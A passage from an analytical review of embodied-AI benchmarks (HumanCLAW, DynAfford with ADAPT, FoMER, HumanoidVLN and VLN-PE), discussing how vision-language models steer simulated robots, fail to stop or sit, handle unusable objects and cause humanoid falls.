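| No verifier | 51% | 2% | 0% | 47.5 |
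| No record of past steps | 65% | 11% | 0% | 88.9 |
| No aim for the next few seconds | 62% | 30% | 0% | 70.3 |
| Ten pictures instead of one | 53% | 13% | 3.8% | 92.3 |

The fall from 27 to 2 per cent is far too large to be chance. The sitting results are less certain, because the percentages suggest a total of only 53 episodes. Success at sitting fell from 18.9 per cent with a record of ten steps to 7.5 per cent with a record of twenty. That would be a drop from ten successes to four, which could easily be chance.

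Without the verifier, episodes ended much sooner, so its main benefit was probably to block premature stops. The share of steps with a collision was lower without it (33 against 41 per cent), so it may have done little to prevent collisions, though the shorter episodes make that comparison unreliable. If the same Gemma model answers both prompts, as seems likely, then just after proposing to stop it can often tell from a picture that the body hasn't arrived. EgoPathBench found a similar inconsistency in models that judged the separate legs of a route correctly but still planned a bad route.

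This makes the verifier an easy improvement but a weak safeguard. It is another judgement from a picture, without the measured distances that a geometric safety filter uses.

### Missing self-awareness or missing sensors

Li and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack "embodied self-awareness", a running estimate of where the body is, how it is positioned relative to the scene, and what its latest movement has caused. They concede that the fault may instead lie in the input, because the models receive only pictures and text, with no signals from the joints and no sense of touch.

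Several results favour the researchers' first explanation. In one episode, an arm knocked over a chair that had been clearly visible a few frames earlier. In another, the legs kept walking into an obstacle that stayed visible straight ahead. All nine models had the same kind of input, yet their success rates in reaching the target ranged from 0.8 to 42.4 per cent, so the input can't explain everything. Extra pictures should also have helped a model notice that the body had stopped moving, but Gemma reached the target in 31 per cent of episodes with two pictures and 28 per cent with five, hardly more than with one. With ten, it did much worse.

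The sitting failures fit the second explanation better. The model has to decide whether to sit after the body has turned round, when the seat is behind it and out of the picture. A person in that position would feel the edge of the seat against their legs. It is also hard to judge a distance of 20 cm from one colour picture without depth, and a stuck body may look much the same as one that has paused.

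Real humanoid robots already measure their joint angles and tilt, and many have depth cameras. Their software could add a line to the prompt reporting, for example, that the last command was to move 40 cm but the body moved 3 cm. HumanCLAW has no version with such a line, and Li and colleagues report no scores for people controlling the body with the same pictures and skills. The experiment is good evidence that the models lose track of the body, but it doesn't establish how much of this problem would remain with ordinary robot sensors. I expect this to differ between sitting down and walking into a visible chair.

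### Objects that stop being usable

A sofa in HumanCLAW is always available, but in DynAfford, a benchmark introduced in *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the object a robot needs may be unusable when the robot reaches it. For example, a microwave may be in use, or a pan may be dirty from earlier cooking. The instruction doesn't mention the problem, so a robot told to put a dirty cloth into a drawer has to notice that it needs washing and wash it first.

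"Affordance" has a looser meaning here than in the tests of robot bodies. The robot can physically put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because a sensible person wouldn't do it. An occupied microwave is closer to a real limit on what the robot can do.

The tasks take place in simulated kitchens and bathrooms. Chen and colleagues tested several existing planners, including CAPEAM and FILM, which had learned from demonstrations. They also tested each of these two with ADAPT, a module that checks an object before the robot uses it. The table gives success rates in rooms absent from the training data.

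| Planner | Objects usable from the start | Objects unusable at first | Unusable at first, with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | 37.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| FILM | 16.7% | 1.8% | 10.8% |

SayCan, the system that multiplies usefulness by the chance of success, scored zero in both conditions, so its result reveals nothing about changing objects.

The researchers gave CAPEAM the correct sub-goals, so wrong sub-goals can't explain its failures. They attribute the whole drop to reasoning about affordances, but the two conditions contain different tasks. Tableware appears in 41 per cent of the tasks with usable objects and 64 per cent of those without, and a task that includes washing a pan also takes more steps. Some of the drop would probably occur even if the planner noticed every dirty pan.

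ADAPT first uses a small VLM to compare the robot's current view with two reference pictures, one of the object in a usable state and one in an unusable state. If the VLM classes the object as unusable, a language model picks a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the program then resumes the postponed action. In one task, CAPEAM alone failed to microwave an egg after 797 steps because it tried the occupied microwave, turned away and never went back. With ADAPT, CAPEAM waited and finished in 206 steps.

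The small VLM had extra training on pictures from the simulator and classified about 75 per cent of objects correctly. With GPT-4o in its place, CAPEAM's success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 1.4 per cent, the same as without ADAPT. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

A further comparison bears on the dispute about HumanCLAW. The researchers replaced ADAPT's visual check with a program that read each object's true state directly from the simulator. Success rose to 46.2 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for ADAPT and 6.2 per cent for CAPEAM alone. On these figures, giving the planner the true state raised success by 40 percentage points, and the visual check achieved only about half of that gain. But the figures for ADAPT and CAPEAM alone don't match the 3.7 and 1.4 per cent in the paper's fuller results, and the paper doesn't explain why. All three success rates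 correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 65 (30, 18 and 4), so they may come from a small selection of tasks.

Checking can also hurt performance. In one task, the microwave was available but half hidden. ADAPT mistook a dishwasher for it, classed the dishwasher as unavailable, waited, and then tried to open it. On tasks with usable objects, adding ADAPT lowered FILM's success rate from 13.6 to 10.7 per cent in familiar rooms but raised it in unfamiliar ones.

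### Questions about several robots

HumanCLAW also uses only one body. The FoMER benchmark, from *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025), covers several but has no closed loop. It has 1,112 questions about recorded pictures and videos, in ten categories such as predicting the next action, assessing risk and judging which actions are possible. The paper reports eight embodiments but lists only seven, one of which is people demonstrating tasks. The rest are mostly robot arms and wheeled robots, with no quadruped.

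A model has to give an answer and explain its reasoning step by step. GPT-4o grades the answer and separately grades the reasoning on ten criteria, including safety and physical cause and effect. This is meant to catch models that guess correctly. In the paper's opening example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model both answer that the robot should withdraw a bolt, but for quite different reasons.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76.3 per cent for reasoning and 58.1 for answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.3 and 60.6. The two scores are on different scales, because the reasoning score averages ten partial grades while a multiple-choice answer gets full marks or none. The gap between them therefore doesn't show good reasoning followed by bad decisions, unlike NaviTrace's case of a correct explanation with a wrong path. Another Qwen model wrote many of the questions and all the first drafts of the reference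 reasoning, which people then corrected. This may favour that model when it takes the test.

On a sample of 50 questions with human grading, volunteers scored 84.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.0. The models did comparatively well on questions about possible actions, where Cosmos-R1, a model built for physical reasoning, scored over 80 per cent. The hardest category was moving politely among people.

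This is the opposite of what HumanCLAW suggests, and FoMER's format probably explains much of it. Each FoMER question comes with well-chosen pictures and covers one moment, and the model's answer has no effect on what happens next. One open-ended question asks which physical properties of a grassy field might affect a robot's stability. The reference answer mentions traction, trees and glare, and a model can produce that list without judging whether this robot would slip on this slope. FoMER also doesn't ask the same question about different robot bodies, so it can't show whether a model's answer changes with the robot.

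The results also differ in how much extra images helped. On the video questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9 per cent with only the middle frame, 63.0 with eight frames and 69.6 with the whole video. In HumanCLAW, Gemma did not clearly benefit from extra pictures. The models and tasks are different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that follows a recorded video well can also use its own past views while it acts.

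### Putting falls back

HumanCLAW removes balance to isolate decisions, but a real robot's decisions can make it fall. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidVLN*, had four simulated humanoids walk on their own legs, each with a locomotion policy trained for its body. Two are Unitree's G1 and H1, and the other two are unnamed internal robots. Four navigation models steered them through 933 episodes in 87 indoor scenes, following written directions and the camera view, with no description of the body.

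An episode succeeds if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal. It counts as a fall if the robot's base drops by at least half its normal height, either quickly or for at least two seconds, or if the base drops somewhat less but faster. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the fall rate.

| Model | G1 (1.32 m) | H1 (1.80 m) | Internal-A (1.61 m) | Internal-B (1.17 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
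| JanusVLN | 44.6% / 7.4% | 29.4% / 30.8% | 50.4% / 2.8% | 49.8% / 10.0% |
| DualVLN | 35.1% / 5.5% | 17.7% / 27.1% | 32.7% / 3.6% | 30.2% / 7.1% |
| NaVILA | 28.2% / 7.9% | 22.0% / 71.0% | 31.7% / 2.7% | 26.8% / 7.0% |
| StreamVLN | 26.8% / 9.5% | 14.4% / 64.5% | 31.8% / 2.7% | 21.5% / 7.9% |

Even the lower fall rates are high for a machine that shares a building with people. The median route is about 10 m long, so a G1 that falls in 8 per cent of episodes falls roughly once every 125 m.

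The same navigation model can lead to few falls on one robot body and many on another. With NaVILA giving the commands, Internal-A fell in 2.7 per cent of episodes and H1 in 71.0 per cent. The model can't account for the whole difference, because H1 also has its own locomotion policy, and a poor one could make it fall whatever the commands. Pham and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to some mixture of body, policy and controller settings.

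The navigation model also affects how often the robot falls. On H1, with the same body and policy, fall rates ranged from 27.1 to 71.0 per cent across navigation models. DualVLN had the lowest rate, but it used a different program to follow its commands. JanusVLN, NaVILA and StreamVLN all used the same kind of program, and their rates still ranged from 30.8 to 71.0 per cent. Some sequences of commands therefore seem to be much harder for H1 to follow without falling, although a model that keeps the robot wandering for longer also gives it more time to fall.

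Stopping was a problem in NaVILA, as it was in HumanCLAW. On average, its robots came within 3 m of the goal in 17 per cent more of the episodes than they stopped within that distance. That margin is wide, so fine judgement of distance can hardly be the main difficulty.

The researchers also ran DualVLN on a real G1 in two rooms, for 20 episodes matched to simulated ones. The robot's final distance from the goal differed by 0.68 m on average between simulation and reality. That is an encouraging sign that the simulator's scenes are realistic, but the comparison doesn't cover falls.

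An earlier platform, VLN-PE, tests wheeled robots and quadrupeds as well as humanoids. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) took navigation models developed in a simulator with idealised movement and ran them on physically simulated robots. Success rates fell by a relative 34 per cent, so a model that had completed half its routes would complete about a third. The researchers attributed the differences between robots mainly to camera height. A model trained on views from one height may do badly at another, even when both robots could physically follow the route. This is a failure of perception rather than a misjudged affordance. Training one model on data from several robots gave the best results.

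VLN-PE leaves out every route with stairs, because its locomotion policies couldn't climb them reliably. HumanCLAW includes stairs, but its body can't fall on them. Neither test can show how often a robot would fall after a model wrongly sent it up a staircase.
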